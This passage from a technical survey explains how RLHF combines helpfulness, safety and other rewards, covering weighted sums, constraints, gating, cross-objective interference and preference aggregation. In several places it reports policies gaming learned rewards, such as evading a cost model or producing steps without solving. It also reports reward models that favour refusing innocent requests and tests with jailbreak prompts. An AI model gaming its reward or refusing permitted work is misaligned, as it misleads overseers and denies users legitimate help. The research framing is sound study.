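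Developers can still put weights on the rescaled rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that the weights often failed to control which objective the model prioritised. When one objective was much easier than the other, the model tended to maximise the easy one whatever its weight. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one had reached a threshold worked better. The threshold has an obvious meaning in mathematics, where a verifier marks the final answer right or wrong, but a learned preference score has no such clear cutoff.

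### Why a threshold needs a zero

Adding the same constant to the rewards of all answers to a prompt doesn't change how they compare, so comparisons can't determine that constant. This is harmless with a single reward, but it can matter when developers combine two. Suppose answer A scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while answer B scores 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. The table shows which answer wins under four rules for combining the scores, before and after adding 5 to both answers' safety scores.

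| Rule | Original scores | Safety scores raised by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | A (6 against 5) | A (11 against 10) |
| Highest minimum | B (2 against 1) | A (5 against 2) |
| Highest product | B (6 against 5) | A (30 against 16) |
| Most helpful with safety of at least 2 | B (A is excluded) | A (neither is excluded) |

The sum picks A both times, but the other rules switch from B to A even though the annotators' preferences haven't changed. A fixed correction can't solve this, because the arbitrary amount may differ from prompt to prompt. So the rules that could protect users from a dangerous answer depend on information that the comparisons don't contain.

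### What weights can reach

Even if both rewards had a common unit, a weighted sum could miss the answer people want. Suppose three answers score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 for helpfulness and safety. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, their weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. The balanced answer wins only if w is both below 0.4 and above 0.6, which is impossible, so best-of-N with a weighted sum will never pick it while the other two are available.

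In the idealised setting, where policies can mix answers freely, weighted sums cover the whole trade-off curve, which consists of the policies that can't raise one average reward without lowering the other. A policy that gives each of the two extreme answers half the time averages 5 on both objectives, which beats always giving the balanced answer. With free mixing, the achievable pairs of averages form a convex set, one whose edge has no dents, so every point on the trade-off curve is optimal for some weights. A limit on KL divergence preserves this property, because a mixture of two policies within the limit is also within it.

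The KL penalty also makes the weights easier to use. Without it, moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the policy from always giving the safe answer to always giving the helpful one. With β = 1 and both answers equally likely at the start, the same change only raises the odds of the helpful answer from 0.82 to 1.22.

This result assumes that the policy can give any answer any probability and that training finds the exact optimum. Real networks have limited parameters and PPO stops early, so some parts of the curve may be out of reach in practice. The result also describes averages, but a user gets one answer. If a user prefers the balanced answer to a coin toss between a dangerous answer and a useless one, no weights on these two rewards can express that preference.

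### Requiring an answer to be good in every respect

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address both the arbitrary zero and the way a sum lets one strength pay for another weakness. For each prompt and objective they choose a reference answer, and they call an answer "good" if people would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref). The transformed reward is its logarithm:

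u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

A constant added to every answer's score is also added to r_ref, so it cancels when r_ref is subtracted. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in every respect.

In an example from the paper, one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two counts, and another has a 45% chance on one count and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to 4.39 for both answers, so a plain sum ranks them equally. Multiplying the probabilities gives 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. At β = 1, training favours the balanced answer by 1.8 to 1, and at β = 0.25 by 11 to 1.

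The transformation also limits how much harm helpfulness can offset. An answer level with the reference scores −0.69, and no answer can score above 0. Once an answer is as helpful as the reference, extra helpfulness can therefore offset at most 0.69 points of harm, while the penalty for harm has no limit. The transformation should also reduce overoptimisation, since a policy gains little from improving answers that already score well. At β = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its odds under the policy by about 10 with raw rewards, but only by about 1.01 with transformed ones.

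Multiplying the two probabilities is correct only if judgements of the two properties are independent for a given prompt and answer. If an answer has a 70% chance of being helpful and a 70% chance of being safe, multiplying gives a 49% chance that it is both. But if annotators doubt its helpfulness and its safety because of the same unclear sentence, the true figure could be close to 70%, and multiplying counts that sentence against the answer twice.

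Wang and colleagues tested the method with small reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model rated it above the untrained policy's median answer on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, both with best-of-N sampling and in PPO training. It was already ahead when the policy had changed only a little, at which point overoptimisation could not explain much of the difference. As the policy changed more, the plain sum's results got worse and the gap grew.

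These results probably overstate how well the method works. The test measured whether answers were good on both counts, which is what the transformation is designed to produce, and the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models.

The method has no weights, but the choice of reference answers has the same effect. A lower reference for safety is easier to satisfy, so training concentrates on helpfulness. In the best-of-N tests, Wang and colleagues used the untrained policy's median score as the reference for both objectives. For PPO, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile after finding that the plain sum worked best with a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness. The scores also still measure how consistently annotators prefer one answer to another. An answer that 60% of people judge worse than the safety reference scores −0.92 for safety, and one that 95% judge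 worse scores −3.00, regardless of how much harm either would cause.

### Limits instead of weights

Developers can also set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was less harmful. The workers also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, after checking it for 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness choices and used the harm data to train a cost model, which gives harmful answers higher scores.

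Comparisons alone leave the cost model's zero point open. The safe/unsafe labels set it, at least as far as annotators apply "safe" consistently across prompts. The model's loss has the usual Bradley–Terry term for pairs, plus terms that push the cost of unsafe answers above zero and that of safe answers below it. This is equivalent to comparing every answer with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe.

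Training then maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice the policy trains on

reward − λ · cost,

where the multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. This is still a weighted sum, but the developer chooses the limit and training looks for the weight.

Three rounds of training, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, reduced the share of answers that crowd workers judged harmful from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. These improvements can't be attributed to the limit alone, because from the second round on, researchers also searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers and added them to the training data.

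Dai and colleagues compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one objective. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still preferred the results of the learned multiplier. With a KL penalty, the exactly optimal constrained policy is also optimal for some fixed weight, so the advantage can't come from reaching trade-offs that no fixed weight could reach. More likely, the multiplier reached a value that the seven weights missed, or changing the weight during training helped.

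A limit on the average cost can still allow dangerous answers. If 90% of answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of 9, the average is zero, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is dangerous. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every answer, but replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce the stricter one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and develops a version that meets this limit with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) mentions another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and makes the trade-off while the model writes.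 But all such limits apply to the learned cost. The cost model in the third round of Safe RLHF classified 86% of answers correctly, and a policy can keep the learned cost low by finding answers that the cost model misclassifies.

Constraints can also guard against overoptimisation. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) studied rewards made of several components, each useful only up to some score. They found that correlation between the components significantly affects where those points lie. Covariance may be one reason. If two rewards each have a variance of 1 and the policy trains on their average, weak optimisation raises each reward in proportion to its covariance with that average. This covariance is 0.5 if the rewards are uncorrelated and 0.9 if their correlation is 0.8. The policy may therefore reach a score that looked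 like a safe stopping point in separate training much sooner when the rewards are correlated than when they are not, and it may differ from the policy that reached that score in separate training.

Their remedy again uses learned multipliers, which steer each component reward to the limit of its usefulness. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which reimplemented the method, reports that the multipliers run from −1 to 1, so a reward that passes its limit can count against an answer. The reimplementation found the limit by training a policy without a KL penalty and tracking a gold reward model's scores. Moskovitz and colleagues also describe a way to find the limits during a single run. As with early stopping, the developer needs a better measure of quality than the rewards themselves.

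With more than two objectives, the developer needs more limits. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) maximises one objective and sets a minimum for each of the others. The mathematics extends easily to more objectives, but someone has to choose each minimum.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

A single set of weights is too rigid for a general assistant, because safety should matter more for a question about explosives than for one about fractions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built a reward model called ArmoRM that adjusts its weights to the prompt. They first trained it to predict ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second, smaller network, called the gate, takes the model's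 features of the prompt as input and produces 19 weights that add up to one.

Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten collections of ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The gate learns whichever weights best predict people's overall choices. Because most of the objectives correlated with verbosity, they also subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective's score, large enough to remove the rank correlation on a reference data set. Lamparth and colleagues have since shown how this kind of correction can shift a bias to another trait.

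ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0 on RewardBench. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model that supplied its internal features scored 83.6, and a reward model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. These scores don't show how much of ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley–Terry model came from the gate and how much came from the detailed ratings.

Gating uses people's overall choices to learn how much weight to give each reward, so it works only if those choices show how people trade one off against the other. If the safer answer is also the more helpful one in nearly every training pair, very different weights predict the choices equally well, and the weights the gate chooses when safety and helpfulness conflict are close to arbitrary. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, the policy can't manipulate them, but a user might be able to by presenting a dangerous request as a school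 exercise.

The detailed ratings that such models need are scarce, so *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on ratings and ordinary comparisons together. The model has one output for the overall preference and others for the individual ratings, all computed from the same internal features. Its loss is the Bradley–Terry loss plus the squared error of the predicted ratings.

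Comparisons improved the rating outputs, and rated answers improved the preference output. With 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated answers, the RewardBench score of the rating outputs rose from 66.0 to 79.9 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. For a smaller Gemma model, the score of the preference output rose from 64.2 to 71.0. When a policy was trained against the model with both outputs, its scores from a gold reward model kept rising, whereas they eventually fell when it was trained against an ordinary reward model.

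To explain the benefit of joint training, Zhang and colleagues prove that a high preference score implies a minimum average rating. The proof assumes that ratings and preferences are positively correlated overall, which is reasonable for most answers. But an average rating can be high even when the safety rating is terrible, so the theorem doesn't help when objectives seriously conflict. Joint training improves the ratings, but it adds no new way to combine them into a single score, and Zhang and colleagues still use either the plain average or a trained gate like ArmoRM's.

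### Is there a principled way to combine rewards?

Each method asks somebody for a decision that the separate comparisons can't supply.

| Method | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, multi-objective decoding or parameter averaging | How much each objective counts |
| Rescaling before adding | That typical differences on each objective matter equally |
| Log-sigmoid transformation | Which reference answer is good enough on each count |
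| Constraints | How much harm is tolerable |
| Gating | Whose overall choices should set the weights |

The claim that there is "no principled way" to combine rewards is therefore too strong. A developer who wants answers that are good in every respect, and accepts the independence assumption, can derive the log-sigmoid sum, while one who wants the most helpful policy within a limit on average harm can derive the learned multiplier. But choosing between these goals requires a value judgement. Given identical data on helpfulness and safety, one developer could weight safety at 1 and another at 10 without either misreading the data.

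Limits are easier to choose than weights. A hospital could probably say how often it would tolerate a dangerous answer, but it would struggle to say whether safety deserves a weight of 1.7. Safe RLHF does use a limit, but it applies to an average learned cost, which does not translate directly into a rate such as one dangerous answer in ten thousand.

Developers can also measure the exchange rate between two objectives directly, by asking people to compare answers that trade one against the other. If people split evenly between two answers, one of which scores 2 points higher on helpfulness but 0.5 points lower on safety, then a point of safety is worth 4 points of helpfulness to them. But people agree least on comparisons like these. In Safe RLHF, crowd workers agreed with each other 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, but only 62% of the time when they had to give one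 overall preference.

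## What happens when one model is trained on competing objectives?

A developer who has decided how much helpfulness and safety should count must still train a single network on both. Researchers often study this problem with HH-RLHF, a collection of comparisons that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. One part covers helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and the two can favour opposite behaviour. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hummer* that a model trained to put harmlessness first may give only broad or overly cautious advice.

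### One reward model for two objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on the helpfulness comparisons in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness comparisons, or both. They used six small language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, three from the GPT-2 family and three from SmolLM2. They trained each language model on each of the three sets of comparisons with three random seeds, which gave 54 reward models.

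The clearest results come from XSTest, which contains dangerous requests and innocent ones that sound dangerous. The table shows how often, on average, the reward models scored the right answer higher.

| Training data | Dangerous requests (refusing is right) | Innocent requests (answering is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% |

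The harmlessness models preferred refusals and the helpfulness models preferred answers, almost regardless of the request. Averaged over the two columns, they were right 52% and 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The mixed models averaged 75%, so only they had learned to tell the two kinds of request apart.

Mixed training does lose accuracy, as Tanwar and Atanasova emphasise. On another set of dangerous requests, the harmlessness models scored the refusal higher 96% of the time and the mixed models only 42%. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialist models judged correctly, the mixed models got 62% right on harmlessness tests and 57% on helpfulness tests. This second comparison sets a demanding standard, because if one model always scored refusing higher and another always scored answering higher, at least one of them would be right on nearly every item.

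For all six language models, the mixed model was less accurate than both specialists on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons. In the SmolLM2 family, its shortfall from the specialists' average shrank as model size increased, from about 6 points at 135 million parameters to 4 at 360 million and 1 at 1.7 billion. There was no such trend in the GPT-2 family, where the shortfalls were about 5, 3.5 and 6 points from the smallest model to the largest.

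Size can help, plausibly because the right score for a refusal depends on the request. If a network represents only whether an answer refuses, the two halves of the data push the weight on that feature in opposite directions, and the effects largely cancel. To fit both halves, the network needs a feature that combines the refusal with the danger of the request, and a better language model is more likely to have one. The GPT-2 results show that extra parameters don't guarantee this.

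The mix of data probably matters too. Tanwar and Atanasova list 161,000 comparisons. If about 115,000 of them concern helpfulness, as in the version that Le and colleagues used, the mixed models were trained on roughly five helpfulness pairs for every two harmlessness pairs. This imbalance could explain part of the models' weakness on dangerous requests, but Tanwar and Atanasova did not vary the proportions.

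### Neurons that serve both objectives

Tanwar and Atanasova then looked for the conflict inside the networks. A neuron is a unit of the network that produces a number, its activation, for each piece of text. They took the 10% of neurons with the highest average activations on the helpfulness data as the helpfulness neurons, and chose the harmlessness neurons the same way. They set these neurons' activations to zero and retested the reward models to see what the neurons contributed.

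Without its harmlessness neurons, the harmlessness model lost about 12 points on harmlessness tests and gained slightly on helpfulness tests. Without its helpfulness neurons, the helpfulness model lost 7 points on helpfulness tests and gained about 5 on harmlessness tests. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that these neurons promote one objective and often suppress the other.

A simpler explanation for the gains is that the change damaged the model and made its scores less informative. The helpfulness model's accuracy on the dangerous requests in XSTest rose from 11.5%, far below chance, to 27.5%, but its accuracy on the innocent requests fell from 91.4% to 70.1%. Nearly all the results on tests with two answers moved towards 50% in this way, as they would if the scores had become less informative. Tanwar and Atanasova also found that scores after the change were weaker and closer to zero. So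 the experiment shows that the neurons matter, but it is weak evidence that they suppress the opposing objective.

About 50% of the helpfulness and harmlessness neurons overlapped, compared with 30% for neurons picked at random in the same proportions from each layer. Although the shared neurons made up less than 5% of the network, switching them off in the mixed model lowered its scores by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons tied to only one objective lowered either score by at most 1.2 points. The shared neurons could still be doing something useful for both objectives, such as recognising the topic.

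To test whether the objectives conflict within shared neurons, Tanwar and Atanasova copied those neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. They scored a test +1 if both copies changed the result in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions and 0 if neither had an effect. On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons and +0.38 for randomly chosen ones, which is good evidence that the two specialists had learned to use the same neurons in incompatible ways. On helpfulness tests, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, a difference too small to show much.

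### Interference with rewards that a program can check

Conflicts like these could be a weakness of small reward models. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found a similar problem with almost no learned rewards. They trained policies on several objectives at once and computed all but one of the rewards with simple rules. (The exception was harmlessness, which a toxicity classifier scored on one of their six data sets.)

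Their main experiment used competition mathematics problems from MATH-500 and three rewards, each either 0 or 1. An answer earned the accuracy reward if its final result matched the reference. It earned the clarity reward if it marked its final result and had visible steps, such as two numbered items or the words "first" and "then". It earned the brevity reward if it was shorter than the average of all answers so far in training.

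Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining the rewards. Five combined the reward values, using methods that included a weighted sum and learned multipliers, and four combined the separate parameter updates for each reward. With eight of the nine methods, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, rose early in training and then fell, while its answers became shorter and clearer. With the ninth, the model failed to learn the task. On Qwen3-1.7B, with the same training procedure, only the weighted sum caused this rise and fall in accuracy.

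Some decline can occur even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each objective alone. The table shows the results at the end of training, averaged over three runs.

| Rewarded for | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.5% | 89% | 60% | 505 |
| Clarity | 13.4% | 95% | 1% | 1,020 |
| Brevity | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 35.9% | 99% | 97% | 113 |

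Accuracy fell 14.1 points from its peak when the model was trained on all three rewards, but only 5.9 points when accuracy was the sole reward. Training on the other objectives therefore caused most of the decline. The combined training still left accuracy above its starting point of 2%. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 48% and ended lower under every method that noticeably changed its behaviour.

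Larger models had the same problem. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 67% to 51% under one of the methods, while Qwen3-8B's rose from 31% to 80%. In code, training on a weighted sum of rewards for passing tests and for brevity shortened programs from 73 tokens to 19, but the pass rate fell from 56.5% to 42.4%.

These results show that interference can occur without a faulty reward model, since the rules scored every answer exactly as Lu and Jiang had specified. But most users would not choose their definition of brevity. The required length falls as the answers get shorter, so cutting further is always rewarded, and a model trained on this reward alone learned to write two-token answers. A sensible fixed limit on length might have caused fewer problems.

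### How an easy objective crowds out a hard one

The covariance identity from single rewards also applies to each part of a weighted sum. In a small training step, the average of reward r_m changes in proportion to

Cov(r_m, total) = Σ_j w_j · Cov(r_m, r_j),

where w_j is the weight on reward r_j and the covariances are taken over the current policy's answers to each prompt. The sum includes the reward's covariance with itself, which is its variance. A reward can therefore fall if the other rewards have negative covariances with it and enough weight.

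Suppose 10% of a policy's answers to a problem are correct and half are short. Long answers are correct 16% of the time and short ones 4%. Accuracy then has a variance of 0.09, brevity has a variance of 0.25, and their covariance is −0.03. If each has a weight of 1 in the total reward, the covariance with that total is 0.06 for accuracy and 0.22 for brevity. Both improve, but brevity improves almost four times as fast. If brevity's weight is raised to 4, accuracy's covariance with the total becomes 0.09 − 0.12 = −0.03, and accuracy falls.

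The total reward still rises in both cases, because its covariance with itself can't be negative. A developer who watches only the total will see steady progress. OpenAI described a similar effect in its early explanation of the GPT-4o update, saying that a new reward had weakened an older one.

Hard objectives such as accuracy are at a further disadvantage on the hardest problems. If all of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong, they all get the same accuracy score, and increasing the weight on accuracy has no effect. The answers still differ in brevity and clarity, so the policy learns only about those from that problem.

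Lu and Jiang checked the identity against actual training, with mixed results. It worked fairly well on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where they rewarded instruction-following, brevity and "helpfulness". They measured helpfulness by the number of words, up to 150, so it conflicted directly with brevity. Its covariance with the total was negative on 42% of prompts, and it was the only reward besides brevity that did not improve. (Brevity started at its maximum and could only fall.)

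On MATH-500, by contrast, accuracy had a negative covariance with the total on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet it fell from 50% to 36%. In a summarisation task, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference text fell from 24% to 5%, although coverage had a negative covariance with the total on only 2% of prompts. Lu and Jiang explain such mismatches by noting that the identity describes a single small step. Another possible reason is that the identity treats each prompt separately, while a network uses the same parameters for all of them. A policy that learns to be brief on problems where brevity doesn't reduce accuracy may also become brief on problems where it needs to write out its working.

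### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

Lu and Jiang propose a method called COVER, which increases an objective's weight when training seems to neglect it. At each step, it measures the covariance between each reward and the credit that the training algorithm gives to each answer, and updates a running average. If that average is below a chosen target, COVER raises the weight according to

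log(new weight) = log(old weight) + η · (target − running average),

where η sets the speed. If the average is at or above the target, the weight stays the same. The method never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share of the total.

With an accuracy target of 0.40, COVER reduced the drop in accuracy on MATH-500 from 0.149 to 0.101 and raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. These are averages of three runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B. However, answers grew from 116 tokens to 189, and the brevity score fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

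The highest targets worked more like a schedule than a controller. The running average normally lay between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.40, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step, from 33% of the total to 74%. With a target of 0.15, within the normal range, the drop was 0.165, no better than with fixed weights. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by giving accuracy more weight from the start. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang did compare COVER with its own average weights held fixed. COVER followed instructions better (0.714 against 0.676), but the fixed weights gave a higher helpfulness score (0.764 against 0.729).

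COVER works best on gradual declines. In the coding task, it reduced the fall in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points, again with longer answers. In the summarisation task, coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps, before the weights had changed much, and ended as low as without COVER. On Qwen2.5-7B, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the drop and left final accuracy higher than with fixed weights.

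### Differences that disappear in a sum

The training algorithm can also discard information about which objective an answer satisfied. When GRPO rescales the total reward, answers with different combinations of rewards can receive the same training signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls this effect reward collapse. Liu and colleagues designed the GDPO method to prevent it.

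Suppose a group has four answers, scored 1 or 0 for accuracy and for brevity.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Signal when adding first | Signal when rescaling first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and long | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and short | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

If the developer adds the rewards first, the first three answers all total 1, so training reinforces a correct answer no more than a wrong one. If the developer rescales each reward first, a correct answer gets +1.73 for accuracy and a wrong one −0.58, while a short answer gets +1 for length and a long one −1. When these are added, the correct answer receives the strongest signal. GDPO then rescales the combined signals across the whole batch so that training does not become more aggressive as the number of rewards grows.

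Accuracy counts for more in this example only because fewer answers are correct than short. If we swap the two columns of scores, so that one answer is short and two are correct, the same arithmetic gives the short wrong answer +0.73 and the correct ones +0.42. Rescaling separately preserves the distinction between the objectives, but it favours the rarer success even when the other objective matters more. It also can't help when every answer in the group is wrong, because the accuracy scores are then all the same.

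Liu and colleagues trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for the right format and another for the right call. The model scored better on both rewards with GDPO than with GRPO, and correctness kept improving throughout training. Lu and Jiang tested nine methods but not GDPO, so their experiments don't show whether it would have prevented the loss of accuracy on MATH-500.

### When objectives improve together

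Objectives can also help each other, though the same two may conflict later in training. When Lu and Jiang rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B only for accuracy, the share of its answers that met the clarity rule rose from 3% to 89%, probably because working through a problem in steps makes a correct result more likely. Rewarding only clarity raised accuracy to about 42% early in training, but accuracy then fell to 13%, apparently because the model learned to produce steps without solving the problem.

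Task difficulty also matters. On GSM8K, a set of easier, school-level word problems, the same model's accuracy rose from 8% to 85% and its clarity from 6% to 100% under a plain weighted sum, while brevity ended at 0.88.

The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650 while its accuracy more than doubled, whereas most of the other models of that size ended near 100 tokens and lost accuracy. Shortening an answer does no harm while there is still padding to remove. Qwen3 differs from the other models in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show why its answers stopped shrinking before accuracy fell.

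Lu and Jiang offer a partial theory. They derive conditions under which a policy's total reward V satisfies

½ · (size of the gradient)² ≥ μ · (best achievable V − current V),

with μ above zero. Training then can't stall far below the best achievable total, because the slope stays steep as long as there is much left to gain. One part of μ is proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy already gives the best answer. Raising p from 1% to 50% multiplies this part by 99. A model that sometimes produces answers that are correct, clear and short is therefore much easier to improve on all three counts. But Lu and Jiang could not calculate μ for real language models, which would be too expensive, and a high μ guarantees only that the total improves.

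The way a developer combines the training data can also create a conflict. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, gave one language model a separate output layer for each objective, trained these layers with DPO and averaged their outputs when generating text. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 72.5% and a score for how engaging the explanations were rose from 0.50 to 0.87. In another experiment with five objectives, all five scores improved, but only engagement rose by more than 0.02.

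The most informative test used only comparisons in which one answer was more helpful and the other more honest. When Shen and colleagues pooled the labels and trained a single output layer, the helpfulness score fell from 0.58 to 0.34 and honesty from 0.30 to 0.07. The pooled labels marked each answer as both better and worse than the other, without indicating which objective each label referred to. With separate layers, the scores instead rose to 0.61 and 0.35. Two other methods that kept the objectives distinct did about as well, so separate layers were not essential. All these scores came from trained reward models, so they may not match people's judgments of the answers.

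Developers can look for such conflicts before they train a policy. Wu and colleagues start with a reward model trained on all the objectives, then train a separate copy further on each one. They measure how much accuracy each copy loses on the other objectives. Their conflict score is the average of the squared losses, with gains counted as zero. If a copy loses 6 points on one objective, loses 2 on another and gains 5 on a third, it contributes (36 + 4 + 0)/3, or about 13.

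They also built a data set designed to have little conflict. GPT-4 scored the answers from an existing collection on six qualities, such as accuracy, conciseness and depth, and each pair then counted only towards the quality on which its answers differed most. If one answer is much deeper but slightly less concise than the other, the reward model learns only about depth from that pair. This reduces contradictory labels but discards evidence about how people trade one quality against the other. The conflict score is also limited because it comes from a fixed set of answers. The experiment with the clarity reward would have looked harmless on any such test at the start of training.

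## What does a single reward mean when people disagree?

Developers usually pool many people's choices to train one reward model, which merges those people's objectives before anyone has chosen how to weight them. Suppose that 60% of people slightly prefer answer A to answer B and gain 1 unit of welfare from getting A instead of B. The other 40% strongly prefer B and lose 3 units from getting A instead. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons and its learned reward is 0.41 higher than B's. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 favours A by 58 to 1. But giving everyone A instead of B changes average welfare by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so B would be better on average.

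The comparisons show how many people prefer each answer, but not how much they care. The welfare calculation also lets one person's gain offset another's loss. Some people would reject that and need another rule for settling the disagreement. Fitting a reward model applies such a rule, even though nobody has chosen it.

### The rule is a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model fit to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. In elections, a Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower.

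The reason is that, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate:

average of P(a beats b) = average of σ(r(a) − r(b)),

with both averages taken over all answers b. The right-hand side rises with r(a), so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a model that can give each answer any score.

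*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people's rankings of three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its 10 comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward, although most people put blue first. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would beat red by 3 to 2. In the same way, a reward model's ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers annotators saw.

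Annotators can also gain by lying. If two of blue's supporters falsely ranked red last, red would win only 5 comparisons and blue would come first with 6. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proposal by Kleine Buening and colleagues to take the median of several fitted models, so that annotators have little to gain from lying.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in people's own rankings. Moving an answer from someone's 10th percentile to their 20th therefore counts the same whether that person finds it slightly dull or dangerous. In their hypothetical example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from mostly well-off students. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so the assistant learns to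 mention the grants less. This benefits the majority slightly but does much more harm to the students who need the money. But using percentiles also limits the influence of people with extreme views, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those people could be dangerous.

A single reward works well when disagreement is only noise. The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility, under mild conditions, if people's deviations from an answer's average utility are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. But that distribution is unlikely to be the same for a contested answer about grants as for an answer about application deadlines. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when people always choose the answer they prefer, no method can recover the ranking by average utility for every population, even from unlimited comparisons.

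### Predicting a range of rewards

Hidden context can also come from annotators' instructions. A reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF isn't given information about whether a choice was about helpfulness or harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. They counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

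Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. One version predicts an average μ and a spread s, and takes the chance that a beats b to be

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, used in the table, gives a probability to each of several possible reward levels. A developer can then score an answer by the average of its range or, more cautiously, by a level that it falls below only 1% of the time.

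| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range, scored by its average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range, scored by its lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score favored the harmful answer about half as often as the ordinary model trained on both kinds of data, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The method also detected the hidden instructions without being given them. The answers themselves explained 63% of the variation in reward for helpfulness data and 53% for harmlessness data, but only 41% for the two combined.

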